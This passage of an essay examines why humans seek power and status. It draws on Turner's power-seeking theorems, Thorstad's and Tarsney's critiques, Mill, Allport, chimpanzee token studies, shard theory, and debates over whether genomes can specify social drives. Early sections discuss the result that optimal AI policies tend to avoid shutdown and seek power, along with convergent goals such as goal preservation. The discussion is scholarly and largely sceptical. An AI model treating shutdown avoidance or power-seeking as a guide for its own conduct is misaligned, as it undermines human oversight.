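Here V\* is the total reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state therefore has high power if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

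The theorem concerns two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment, neither of which the agent can reach in any other way. The first part contains a copy of every possibility in the second. The theorem states that, among all the ways to shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is usually a state that leads only to itself, so for most reward functions in this sense an optimal policy avoids it.

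If the accountant becomes head of department, she can later choose between a seat on the board, a job at a rival firm and early retirement. If she signs a different contract, she stays at her present desk. Suppose that taking the post carries no penalty, that all four outcomes arrive at the same time and last, and that her reward for each comes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best of the four, with no chance of a tie. Three of them require the post, so taking it is optimal for 75% of reward functions. Counting the ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the outcomes gives the same answer, since staying at her desk has the highest reward in only six of the 24.

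If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 0.75, while a single one averages 0.5. These averages are the powers of the two positions on Turner's definition. She will usually do best to accept the promotion, even though the calculation includes no liking for rank.

Knowledge is useful for similar reasons. As Tarsney explains, free information never makes an agent's options worse, because the agent can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. This is closely related to Good's Theorem. Suppose the accountant has offers from two firms and knows that one of them is about to fail, but not which. Guessing gives her a 50% chance of a lasting job, while seeing the firms' accounts first makes her certain to get one. Seeing them is worth up to half the difference in value between a job that lasts and one that does not. If she has already turned down both offers,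 and the accounts could not affect any other decision, they are worth nothing to her. Instrumental reasoning can therefore explain someone's desire for the answer to a question only if some choice might depend on it.

### Why usefulness may not be enough

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals with the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people try to earn money, but far fewer pursue it in ways that greatly harm others. Very few want to rule the world, and most would find it unappealing even if they could do it.

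Thorstad argues against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. His point is a weaker objection to the instrumental account of human ambition, because someone who reasons well about means also considers the harm they would do to her other goals. If she cares about her colleagues, she will count having to betray them as a reason against seeking a promotion. Like Thorstad, she will accept a salary but won't rob a bank. Instrumental reasoning should therefore produce moderate ambition in people with many different goals. It is harder to explain in this way why someone would keep pursuing power when doing so badly harms everything else he values, unless, as Hobbes argued, he needs more power to keep what he has.

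Thorstad also doubts that counting reward functions reveals much about how anyone will behave. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Shuffling would swap these numbers, but he could not easily have become a person who preferred the robbery. Agents act on the values that upbringing or training has shaped, not on shuffled versions of them.

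The accountant's 75% is therefore not an estimate of how many accountants should want promotion. If most accountants like their current jobs, the true figure could be much lower. But we know more about people's final goals than about those of an unknown AI system. Most people want safety, comfort, company and a good life for their children, so one can ask directly whether power would help with those, and it often would. The instrumental account of human ambition can therefore hold without the theorem, but it then depends on facts about what people want and what power does for them.

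The number of states available to an agent can also be a poor guide to how much freedom it has. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours going there. Similarly, a prisoner who may choose between a thousand identical cells has many options but little freedom. One could reply that options should count only if the agent cares about the differences between them. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it abandons the counting method that produced the result.

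Keeping options open is also different from controlling other people. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, without strong assumptions about an agent's design, the only convergent goals are keeping options open, preserving one's present goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow has also argued that disempowering people may close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. A manager who makes everyone afraid of her can give more orders but may no longer get honest advice.

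### When nobody can say which option is more powerful

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis, but he proves that nobody can always rank options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. One of the cases in his proof can be pictured as a hiring committee with four candidates. A member may have one of two rights:

| | Right to strike out one candidate, with equal chances for the other three | Right to favour one candidate, who gets a 1/2 chance while the others get 1/6 each |
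|---|---|---|
| **Member who would be happy with anyone but one** | Certain to be happy | Happy with probability 5/6 |
| **Member who would be happy with only one** | Happy with probability 1/3 | Happy with probability 1/2 |

Someone who is easy to please should want the veto, and someone who is hard to please should want the right to favour a candidate. Neither right gives more power in a sense that would predict which one a person would choose without knowing their tastes.

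The difficulty largely disappears when an agent could get absolute or nearly absolute power. If a committee member could appoint anyone she liked, that would be at least as good for her as either right, whatever her tastes. But even the most powerful people cannot expect anything close to absolute power over the world. Tarsney notes that, among many competing agents, seeking power usually carries great risks and closes off some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence may then predict very little. For human beings, the useful prediction is that how much power people seek will depend on what else they want. If people who most want a quiet life also long for high office, their longing probably has a source other than instrumental reasoning.

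### How people select their plans

Even when one option is clearly the most useful, an agent has to think of it and be willing to choose it. Imagine two accountants with the same goals and the same opportunities. One considers every route to promotion and takes the most promising. The other never considers undermining a colleague, and stops looking when she finds a route that seems good enough. The same routes would work for both, but they will behave differently. Any prediction that agents will seek power therefore includes an assumption about how they turn goals into plans.

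Turner and colleagues' theorem is about optimal policies, which real people rarely follow. Turner said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that humans and their goals are not necessarily well modelled as maximising an objective. But people don't have to choose perfectly to benefit from having more options. Suppose the accountant will accept any outcome that is good enough, and each outcome independently has a 50% chance of being good enough. If three outcomes are open to her, she has an 87.5% chance of finding at least one she will accept, compared with 50% if only one is open.

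On this view, a person who seeks a promotion must still see where it could lead. That is a reasonable assumption about an adult planning her career. Foresight is a much less plausible explanation when a two-year-old insists on choosing the game, or when a man interrupts a stranger he will never meet again.

### When the desire should disappear

If people want power only as a means, their desire for it should depend on how useful they expect it to be. They would want useless power if they wrongly believed it would help them, ignore useful power if they did not see its use, and stop wanting a form of power once they learned that it no longer brought them anything.

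The speed of this change helps distinguish reasoning from a learned or inborn drive. Someone who learns that her old banknotes are worthless has no reason to collect more, even if money has served her well for forty years. A learned drive should take longer to fade, and an inborn one need not fade at all. A delay would not rule out reasoning, since people often follow a plan for a while without reconsidering it. But they should stop once they accept that the plan has lost its point.

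If the instrumental account is right, the desire for power should also vary between societies. Where courts and police protect property, people have less need to overpower their neighbours, so the main reason Hobbes gave for seeking ever more power should weaken. Where ancestry fixes a person's rank, nobody would save money to raise it. Either pattern would support the instrumental account, although people with an inborn or learned desire for rank might also give up where they had no hope of success.

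Power that has no possible use is hard to find outside an experiment. A billionaire who keeps buying companies may enjoy control, but he may also fear rivals, lawsuits or a future government. Hobbes's account is especially hard to test with such cases, because it explains the pursuit of power by dangers that may never arrive. Knowledge raises the same problem, since a fact with no use today may matter next year. Experiments in which power or knowledge has no use are therefore much better evidence than the lives of ambitious people.

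## The view that learning turns means into ends

On the third view, a billionaire who has no further use for money probably first wanted wealth and control for what they would get him. Because they repeatedly got him what he wanted, he came to want them for themselves. His ambition is now a final goal, but he acquired it through learning, so this explanation does not require an innate desire for power.

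### Mill on money, power and fame

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill needed this view to defend his claim that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. His opponents replied that people also want other things, such as virtue, for their own sake. Mill agreed, but answered that something can begin as a means to happiness and later become part of it.

Mill's clearest example is money, which in itself is no more desirable than a heap of "glittering pebbles". Yet people often want to possess it more than to spend it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. He explains this by association. Money has helped to satisfy so many other desires that merely having it makes people happy, and failing to get it makes them unhappy.

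Mill says much the same of power and fame, except that both bring some immediate pleasure that at least seems natural, whereas money brings none. He still thinks their main attraction is the "immense aid" they give to our other wishes, and that their association with all those wishes makes the desire for them so intense. So he allows that people may be born with some liking for power, but holds that experience supplies most of the desire's strength. His evidence was observation of himself and others, which can show that adults want power for its own sake, but not how much they would have wanted it if it had never helped them get other things.

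Critics have accused Mill of contradicting himself by saying both that money is worth having only for what it buys and that people desire it for itself. The two claims are compatible if people start out wanting money for what it buys and later come to want it for itself. An accountant can want a promotion at twenty-five to pay her rent, and want one for its own sake at fifty, when she owns her house.

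### Allport's functional autonomy

The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, turned this idea into a general theory of personality. He argued against McDougall and Freud, who traced adult motives to a few instincts that everyone shares. Allport accepted that every motive has an origin, perhaps in the bodily needs of infancy, but argued that it later becomes independent of that origin, much as a grown tree no longer lives off its seed. A man who went to sea to earn a living may become a rich banker and still long for the sea. A businessman who has been secure for years may ruin his health, and sometimes his finances, to carry on with his plans. Allport applied the theory to knowledge too. A student may choose a subject because it is compulsory, or because the class meets at a convenient hour, and become absorbed in it for life.

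He also cited experiments on rats. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it after eating their fill. Others kept taking a long, difficult path for a time after they had learned a short one. In a third experiment, the researcher twice put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal, although a microscope showed no remaining irritation.

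These results show that behaviour can outlast its original reason, but a month of ear-cleaning is limited evidence about lifelong ambition. Allport noted that the report did not say whether the habit was permanent. In his everyday examples, the later motive may have been there all along. Perhaps the sailor always liked the sea. Allport also describes a mother who at first looks after her baby only out of duty and comes to love it. She could have an inborn response to infants that takes close contact to develop.

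McDougall had objected that if means turn into drives, the most practised skills should have the strongest pull, yet nobody longs to get dressed. Allport replied that a skill is a motive only while it is imperfect. Small children walk for the sake of walking until it becomes automatic. Interests last when nobody can complete them, so a scholar always has another problem to solve. Ambition fits this account well, since nearly every rank has another above it. But people leave many things unfinished without minding, so the account still has to explain why rank matters to someone in the first place.

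### Chimpanzees that worked for tokens

Conditioned reinforcement, in which a signal of primary reward becomes rewarding in itself, is one explanation of how something neutral can start to matter. According to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner paired a clicking sound with food, then found that the click alone reinforced lever pressing.

The best-known demonstrations used chimpanzees and poker chips. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947) describes how John Wolfe, working at Yale in the 1930s, taught six young chimpanzees to put chips into a vending machine that gave them a grape for each one. At first the chimpanzees had little interest in the chips. Once they could buy grapes, they scrambled for white chips and stole them from one another, but ignored brass slugs that fitted the slot and bought nothing. They lifted a heavy handle for chips as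 readily as they had for grapes. Velt stopped working if he had to wait an hour to spend his chips, but Moos and Bimba worked for chips they could not spend until the next day.

Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's experiments and a 1937 study by Cowles as showing that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they respond to the food it buys. Some writers took Wolfe's results as a sign of symbolic thought. Skinner disagreed. In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, he describes conditioning a rat to behave similarly, to show that conditioning could explain the chimpanzees' behaviour. His rat shows that the task doesn't require symbolic thought, though the chimpanzees could still have used it. *Token Reinforcement*, Hackenberg's (2009) review of the later research, stresses both what tokens share with other kinds of reinforcement and how they differ.

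It is less clear that the chips ever became ends, because the chimpanzees behaved as if they understood them as means. Moos once earned 185 chips in ten minutes, but he worked less when he already had some. When he started with nothing, he almost always lifted the handle at least a hundred times. When Wolfe gave him 30 chips beforehand, he lifted it only thirteen times, and repeated tests gave the same result. Mill's miser, by contrast, wants more money the more he has. The chimpanzees also chose chips according to their needs at the time. Thirsty animals took red chips, which bought water. When a chimpanzee called Bula heard her friend crying in another room, she found a yellow chip, which bought a ride back to the living quarters.

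A capuchin monkey called Trader is a better candidate for Mill's theory. He had learned to exchange coloured chips for different foods, but he sometimes handed over green chips for bread, which he would not eat, and yellow chips that bought nothing. He usually did this after eating a lot of his favourite food. Natural History jokes that he traded for the sake of making a deal, but he may just as well have been acting from habit or playing.

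Power resembles a token that can be exchanged for many rewards. Behaviour analysts call such a token a generalised conditioned reinforcer, and expect it to keep its value when a person has had enough of any one reward. In one small experiment, two children who had just eaten snacks did less work for more snacks, but no less for tokens, which they exchanged for leisure items instead. This helps to explain why a well-fed, well-paid executive might still want power, since he has rarely had enough of everything it brings.

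### How value spreads, and how it fades

Temporal-difference learning, a rule that computer scientists devised and neuroscientists use to model learning in the brain, makes the process precise:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the value the learner currently assigns to a situation s, r is the reward that comes with it, and V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows. As before, γ is the discount factor. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner got and what she expected. The learning rate α determines how much of that error she corrects each time.

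Suppose a girl gains influence over her classmates, and one step later they help her. She already values the help at 1, and influence brings no reward of its own, so r is 0. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5, the first experience raises the value of influence from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The second adds half of the gap between 0.45 and 0.9. After three experiences her classmates stop helping, so nothing of value follows influence any more.

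| Experience | What follows influence | Value of influence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help | 0.45 |
| 2 | Help | 0.675 |
| 3 | Help | 0.788 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0.394 |
| 5 | Nothing | 0.197 |
| 6 | Nothing | 0.098 |

If the help had continued, the value would have approached 0.9. The value of anything that regularly came one step before influence, such as winning the captaincy of a team, would have approached 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The rule stores only a single number for each situation, not where that number came from, so the girl can want the captaincy without thinking about help.

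The second half of the table shows the value of influence fading to below 0.001 after ten experiences without help. Byrnes relied on this kind of fading in his argument about admiration, and it is also the main objection to this view. Allport conceded that a dog stops salivating at a bell if food never accompanies it. Yet ambition often persists in people who have all they need. Under this rule, an apparent final goal is only a prediction of reward that experience has not yet corrected.

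### Why ambition might not fade

One possible answer is that the payoff rarely stops completely. If help follows influence at random half the time, the value of influence varies around an average of 0.45 and never disappears. Animals that have received only occasional rewards also tend to persist longer once the rewards end. The simple rule does not predict this, because it halves the value at the same rate whatever the history. But a learner who tries to detect a change would persist. A single failure suggests a change if help has always come, but if help has come one time in ten, ten failures in a row would happen by chance about 35% of the time. Careers in politics or business reward people irregularly, so an ambitious person could go unrewarded for years before concluding that the effort was pointless.

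Habit is another answer, and Mill had already given it. He argued that will starts as a product of desire, but that people can go on willing from habit what they no longer desire. An elderly chairman may read every report before breakfast for this reason. Habit explains much less well why a retired executive studies an unfamiliar industry so that he can run another company, because he is doing something new.

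The most convincing answer is that power keeps bringing social rewards after it has stopped bringing anything a person needs. The rich man's staff laugh at his jokes, and people return his calls. If he was born liking friendly attention, each of these occasions rewards him again, so his position should keep its learned value. But this answer relies on an inborn social reward. The more that reward resembles a reward for being admired, the closer the learning view comes to the view that people evolved to want status. The two views still differ if people are born liking only smiles and warm voices and have to learn that rank brings them.

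The rule also corrects a value only when the learner finds out what actually happens. A ruler who expects disaster if he loses power will never give it up, so he will never discover that he would have been safe. Such fear could indefinitely preserve an old desire to hold on to power, though it does less to explain why someone would want more power.

### Separating habit from calculation

Psychologists use outcome-devaluation experiments to test whether an animal acts to get a particular result. They teach a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats. They return the rat to the lever but give it no food, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat that presses because it expects the food should press less from the start, while a rat that presses from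 habit should carry on. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran such experiments in the early 1980s and found that rats could reduce their pressing at once. Adams also found that rats with much longer training kept pressing.

The girl in the earlier example shows why the test works. Suppose somebody tells her that her classmates' help is now worthless. If she calculates the value of influence from what it would get her, that value drops to zero immediately. If she relies on the stored number, it stays at 0.788 until she has gained influence again and found that nothing good follows. Allport's well-fed rats behaved as if they relied on a stored value, while Wolfe's thirsty chimpanzees, which picked the chips that bought water, behaved more as if they calculated.

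An ambitious adult who fails to adjust might be acting from habit or might want power for its own sake. Changing what leads to power would help distinguish the two. If an accountant volunteers for projects out of habit, she will keep volunteering even when it no longer leads to promotion. If she wants the position itself, she will learn whatever a new director rewards. Skinner's click passed this test because it could reinforce lever pressing without food, but an inborn desire for rank would pass too. To show that the desire was learned, researchers would need to remove every reward, including social ones, and see whether the desire fades.

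### Shard theory

Alex Turner, whose theorem concerns optimal policies and power, and Quintin Pope proposed a modern version of the learning view in 2022. They take human values to be "contextually activated influences on decision-making", which they call shards, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. Similar thoughts then become more likely in similar situations, and over time the person comes to value the friendship.

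Pope and Turner begin with a simpler case, which *shard theory is it true for humans* retells. A baby who enjoys juice learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, and eventually to work out where it might be. By then the baby has a world model, and the juice shard can favour plans that the model predicts will lead to juice. Several shards may favour different plans, and what the person does depends on how strongly each shard favours its plan.

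Habit alone does not explain why people pursue plans they have never tried. A shard can favour such a plan if the person expects it to lead to something she has learned to value. The retired executive could therefore have learned to want control and seek it in an industry he knows nothing about. Shard theory also helps explain why ambition depends on the setting. The accountant may compete hard at the office, where success has brought her praise, and happily let her husband plan every holiday.

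Pope and Turner think the genome provides crude reward circuitry and a general ability to learn, and that experience builds complicated values from these. Byrnes agrees with much of this but thinks people have an inborn drive for admiration, so the dispute is mainly over how specific the inborn rewards are. Writers on AI describe a similar process, called "intrinsification", in which a trained system comes to value a useful means for its own sake.

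Shard theory predicts too little, because almost any adult value is compatible with some history of rewards, and nobody has a full record of anyone's childhood. One sympathetic reader of the original essay asked for a definition precise enough to test, including how many neurons make up a shard and whether that number changes. Without a definition like that, the theory explains how a person could acquire a desire for power but cannot be used to predict which people will.

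### Why everyone might learn to want status

A reader who disputed Byrnes's case for an inborn status drive argued that people in every society could learn to want status from their own experience, so the desire could be universal without being inborn. Babies encounter social signals from the beginning and depend on other people's care to survive, so they all have reason to learn, early and thoroughly, that it matters what others think of them. Similarly, nearly every child in a house with a stove learns not to touch it, even though only the pain of a burn is inborn.

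The reader also complained that Byrnes counted both the universality of the drive and its variation between people as evidence that it is innate. It is hard to see what evidence could then count against an innate drive.

Byrnes answered that differences between cultures usually suggest that people have learned a local norm, while differences between people who grew up in similar surroundings suggest an inborn drive of varying strength. If a habit were simply a good idea, he reasoned, most people in those surroundings would have picked it up. The reader accepted this clarification, but the argument about similar surroundings is weak. Two sisters who grow up in the same house can have very different experiences of praise, so a habit that is a good idea for a popular child may be a bad idea for her shy sister.

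Each side could also explain the other's examples. Byrnes had written that it would be far more exciting to find out that Taylor Swift thinks fondly of you than that an ordinary person does. The reader thought this needed no special drive, since a brain that predicts outcomes would expect many benefits from a star's attention. Byrnes had also suggested that people with a lot of status may get used to it. The reader found this easier to explain by learning, because someone with plenty of respect gains less from a little more, just as Moos gained less from extra chips.

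The reader then offered himself as a counterexample, saying he was aware of no feelings about status. Byrnes replied that inborn drives can vary in strength, and that this reader's status drive could be very weak. He compared it to hunger, which his own children barely seem to notice, although they become steadily more irritable until they eat. The comparison is fair, but if the drive can vary this much, Byrnes's theory is equally compatible with a person who has no interest in status and a person obsessed with it. The learning view can explain both people just as easily by supposing that they had different childhoods.

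## Whether a genome can specify a desire for power

The inborn and learned accounts can both explain why the same people want status, so it would help to know whether a genome could specify a desire for status or power. If it could not, nobody is born with such a desire, however early it appears. In 2022 Alex Turner argued that a genome almost certainly could not. He started from a difficulty that Byrnes had described earlier that year in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of an online introduction to brain-like AI.

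Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genome-specified circuits and supplies primary rewards. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out random and acquires everything a person understands. In another chapter, *Two subsystems*, he asks readers to imagine the human brainstem rewarding high social status, as a squirrel's might reward burying nuts, but says this is oversimplified.

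The brainstem has no concept of status, which complicates the idea that a genome could specify a desire for it. The cortex does, but only as one unlabelled pattern of activity among a vast number. If Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you are cute, you may be thrilled, but you may not care if Jun tells you that Fang does. Both thoughts are the same kind of activity in the same kind of tissue, and nothing inborn marks one as exciting. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

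### Turner's argument

Turner's argument has four steps:

1. Nobody is born with the concept of power. A child acquires it as part of her world model.
2. The world model is probably in the cortex, and the connections of the cortex probably start out random. The neurons that come to represent power will therefore be in different places in different people.
3. To reward a thought, an inborn circuit needs a connection to the neurons that represent it. The genome would have to specify that connection before the thought exists, without any way to predict where it will form.
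4. The genome therefore cannot wire a reward to the thought of seeking power, or to the thought that somebody else has higher status.

He compares the genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees. The engineers could write a formula that rewards the AI for each tree it believes exists, but they cannot say before training which part of the network will represent trees.

Genes influence every thought indirectly, because they help build the whole brain. Turner denies only that the genome can specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about power. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places in every baby, so he accepts that the genome could connect them to a detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. On this argument, an accountant could be born liking her director's smile but not the thought of controlling the budget.

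Turner set out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true. The first is that the genome accesses learned concepts by a method that AI engineers could copy, and the second is that it does so by a method they could not copy. The third, which he favoured, is that the genome cannot access most of the interesting things people think about.

The second step is the easiest to dispute, because concepts might form in predictable places even in a cortex that starts out random. Edge detectors develop near where signals from the eye arrive, shape detectors develop a little further on, and the concept of a person might reliably develop at a certain distance beyond them. An inborn circuit could then connect to that place. Turner replied that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit connected to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, and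 they would lack whatever values the circuit supports. But they care about other people as much as anyone does. He concluded that either no such circuit exists or it does little to explain why people care about each other.

One reader objected that a difference in a brain's layout need not change how the brain represents people or how an inborn circuit finds that representation. Turner's example is also about caring for others, not wanting status. To rule out a location-based reward for status, he would need evidence that people blind from birth want status as much as sighted people do, and he gave none.

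### Turner's changes of mind

Turner at first gave a probability of less than 4% that evolution had found some way to detect thoughts about other people. After talking to Richard Ngo, he gave about 8% to a slightly different claim, that the genome reaches several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered this to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of the word "innate" and his example of pecking in chicks. The example was a weak reason to lower the estimate, because pecking does not depend on a learned concept and so provides little evidence about whether genes can reach one.

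In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30% because of gradient routing, a way of training artificial neural networks in which the trainers control which part of the network learns from which data. This lets them roughly control where a concept forms. If something similar happens in the brain, so that what a child learns about other people collects in a particular patch of cortex, the genome could wire a reward to that patch without encoding the details of what the child learns. Turner said it was unclear whether the genome can do this or does.

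A tenfold increase is a large concession, since he had presented the argument as strong evidence. But his 30% estimate is for several mental events of any kind, so the chance that power is one of them should be lower.

### Finding a concept by example

Another reader replied to Turner that the genome could pick out a concept without specifying where in the brain it will form. The genome could carry something like a few compressed pictures of trees, and a search of the developed brain could then find the neuron that responds to them most strongly. The same method might work for death. The examples could be what follows severe illness and pain, what resembles dreamless sleep, and what leaves other creatures unable to do anything. The match need not be exact, since people who believe in ghosts and people who don't can agree that the dead have lost most of their ability to affect the world.

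Turner thought that picking out a concept by example was the kind of scheme that sounds plausible but usually fails when tried, and that the genome could not specify the example concepts either. Another objection was that adults often have to explain to children that death is not just a long sleep, and that anyone who values anything can see that death would be bad for what they value. That would make the fear of death instrumental. The reader conceded that this fear might come from other fears, but did not accept that a genome could never pick out a concept by example.

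For power, the result would depend on the examples. Suitable ones might be a rival backing away, a group falling silent when you speak, and another child handing over a toy. A search for what these have in common would find something like "others give way to me". It would probably miss the power to approve a budget, so even if the method works, the concept it finds would be closer to dominance than to power in general.

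Newly hatched chicks have an inborn circuit that responds to any large thing moving nearby. That thing is nearly always a parent, and the chick learns to recognise and follow it. If the chick sees a person or a glider at the right age, it may follow that instead. Another reader proposed that many human values form this way, with a crude inborn signal standing in for a concept until the person learns it. Turner answered that the chick relies on something it can see, so the genome never had to refer to a learned concept. He could not think of any signal that would reliably accompany being cheated. Status is an easier case for the proposal because deference is visible.

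Another reply concerned signals from inside the body. Animals had circuits for regulating hunger and responding to danger long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns to predict what those circuits will do. Merely thinking about a threatening stranger with a weapon may speed up a person's heart. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these signals, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts.

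Part of this dispute is about words. Turner accepts that genes can indirectly influence how much people seek power, but one critic complained that others might call the same influence direct. Another reader suggested looking instead for a gene whose only effect is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Finding one would show that the genome has fine control over the desire, whatever the mechanism, though it would be hard to prove that the gene had no other effects.

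### From a face to a wish for admiration

Byrnes accepts that the cortex starts out random, so he needs a mechanism that works without fixed locations. He proposes one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (latest version May 2026).

The brainstem has crude detectors for sensory cues such as faces, voices and the way people walk. Byrnes proposes that any of these detectors can switch on a single signal, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" (member of the same species) flag.

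The next component is a predictor, a group of neurons that receives many signals from the cortex and learns which of them tend to accompany the flag. If you often meet a woman called Zoe, the predictor will learn to respond to the pattern of activity that represents her. That pattern will be in a different place in somebody else's brain, but their predictor will learn it just as well. The predictor can then switch on the flag by itself, so that thinking about Zoe has some of the effect of seeing her. This gets around the third step of Turner's argument, because the genome specifies the predictor and the source of its training signal, and the connection is learned.

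The predictor could easily learn the wrong thing. If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the thought of her might become frightening. Byrnes thinks reflexes prevent this by pulling your eyes and attention to the spider before much learning happens, and that the predictor hardly learns while you are only imagining something.

The fourth step is one of the less certain ones. Another predictor learns from your own body, so that the conscious feeling of stress comes to predict physical arousal. When the flag goes on, your brain briefly stops attending to your own bodily state, so any feeling represented in your cortex at that moment is probably the one you associate with Zoe. If she looks pleased, a predictor trained entirely on your own pleasure responds to hers. This lasts a fraction of a second, and you don't have to try to see things from her point of view.

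The brainstem now has a signal that another person seems pleased, and it can turn this into a reward. Byrnes adds two adjustments. The reward is positive if you regard the person as a friend and negative if you regard her as an enemy, and it is larger when the encounter feels important. A simplified version would multiply the three quantities:

reward = importance × friendliness × the other person's pleasure

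If your boss and your neighbour are both friends (+1) and equally pleased (0.5), but meeting your boss has an importance of 0.8 and meeting your neighbour 0.2, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.1. If your boss is an enemy (−1), your reward is −0.4 when she is pleased and 0.4 when she is equally displeased.

So far this explains compassion and spite. The desire for admiration depends on when the circuit is most active. You are especially likely to notice someone when she meets your eye, turns to face you or says hello, and at those moments she is thinking about you. When your brain rewards you for her pleasure, that pleasure is therefore usually connected with you. You come to want Zoe to feel good about you in particular, even when she is not in the room.

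In this account, the genome specifies a reward for the apparent pleasure of others, with no separate reward for being admired. Admiration becomes attractive because of when that reward arrives. Byrnes uses this to explain why compassion and the wish for admiration vary separately. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who reacts when someone looks straight at her but hardly reacts to people at the edge of her vision or to distant voices. She should end up wanting admiration more than she wants others to be happy. Someone with the same reward but a different pattern of attention might end up wanting others' happiness more. The desire for status would then be partly inborn and partly learned.

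Byrnes used to think that how much people want someone's admiration depends on how much they admire that person, but he now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake. For example, his nine-year-old son works hard to make his parents laugh and to impress them with what he knows, but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him.

A wish to be feared could work in the same way, with the other person's fear or submission in place of pleasure. Byrnes points out a flaw in this version, which is that you would be rewarded when your friend gave in to a bully who was threatening you both. He suggests the circuit might switch off when you are afraid yourself.

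All of these drives respond to how other people seem to feel. Byrnes argues that they could not respond directly to what others see or think, because the brainstem can use a signal for arousal or pain but not one for a saxophone. Nor could it use a signal for a political office or a majority of votes. His mechanism could therefore produce a desire to be admired or feared, but not a desire for power as such.

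Byrnes is confident about the sensory detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, but he calls the particular social drives speculative. Rodent experiments support the general approach by showing that groups of cells in the hypothalamus can produce innate social reactions. Rats will also choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, and will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes admits that a simple inborn liking for another rat's happy squeaks could explain this. To test his theory, he suggests finding the brainstem's face detector and studying each group of cells it connects to. Until someone does that, his sketch shows how a genome could avoid Turner's problem, but not that the human genome does so.

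### The genomic bottleneck

A separate argument concerns how much information a genome can hold. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared the size of the human genome with the complexity of the brain's wiring. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron from 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would take

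10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter described wiring. Zador calls this constraint a "genomic bottleneck". It does not affect every animal. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome has room to specify them all.

The bottleneck rules out a genome that lists every connection in an adult human brain, including those that represent power, but it still allows inborn desires, because a genome can contain short rules that produce a great deal of structure. For example, a rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours will wire up a grid of any size. Another of Zador's examples is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, which specifies a complicated network by the goal it has to meet. A reward can similarly guide what a brain learns without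 specifying the result. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a related 2016 proposal that evolution built many specific "cost functions", measures of error that train different parts of the cortex.

Zador himself thinks that most animal behaviour is innate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs its own species' type of burrow. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces when they first see them, although they must learn to recognise individuals.

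A single detector would also take up little space in the genome. Suppose a circuit that responds to a lowered gaze needed 10,000 connections, and the genome listed each one in 37 bits. The list would take 370,000 bits, or about 0.006% of the genome. Lack of space is therefore a poor reason to deny that people have an inborn reward for status. Turner's difficulty is where to connect such a reward, and a larger genome would not resolve it.

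Simulations suggest that a small genome can also carry quite specific abilities. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 636,010 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. They also trained a much smaller "genomic" network to calculate the strength of the connection between two neurons from their labels. With 1,973 parameters, the genomic network could generate a digit-recognising network that was right 94% of the time before any training. The ordinary network started at 10% and reached 98% after training. When the genomic network had 613 parameters, the network it generated was right 79% of the time before training. In the video game BeamRider, networks compressed about 3,500-fold played almost perfectly from the start. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) likewise found that compressed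 networks could match directly trained ones on both of its tasks.

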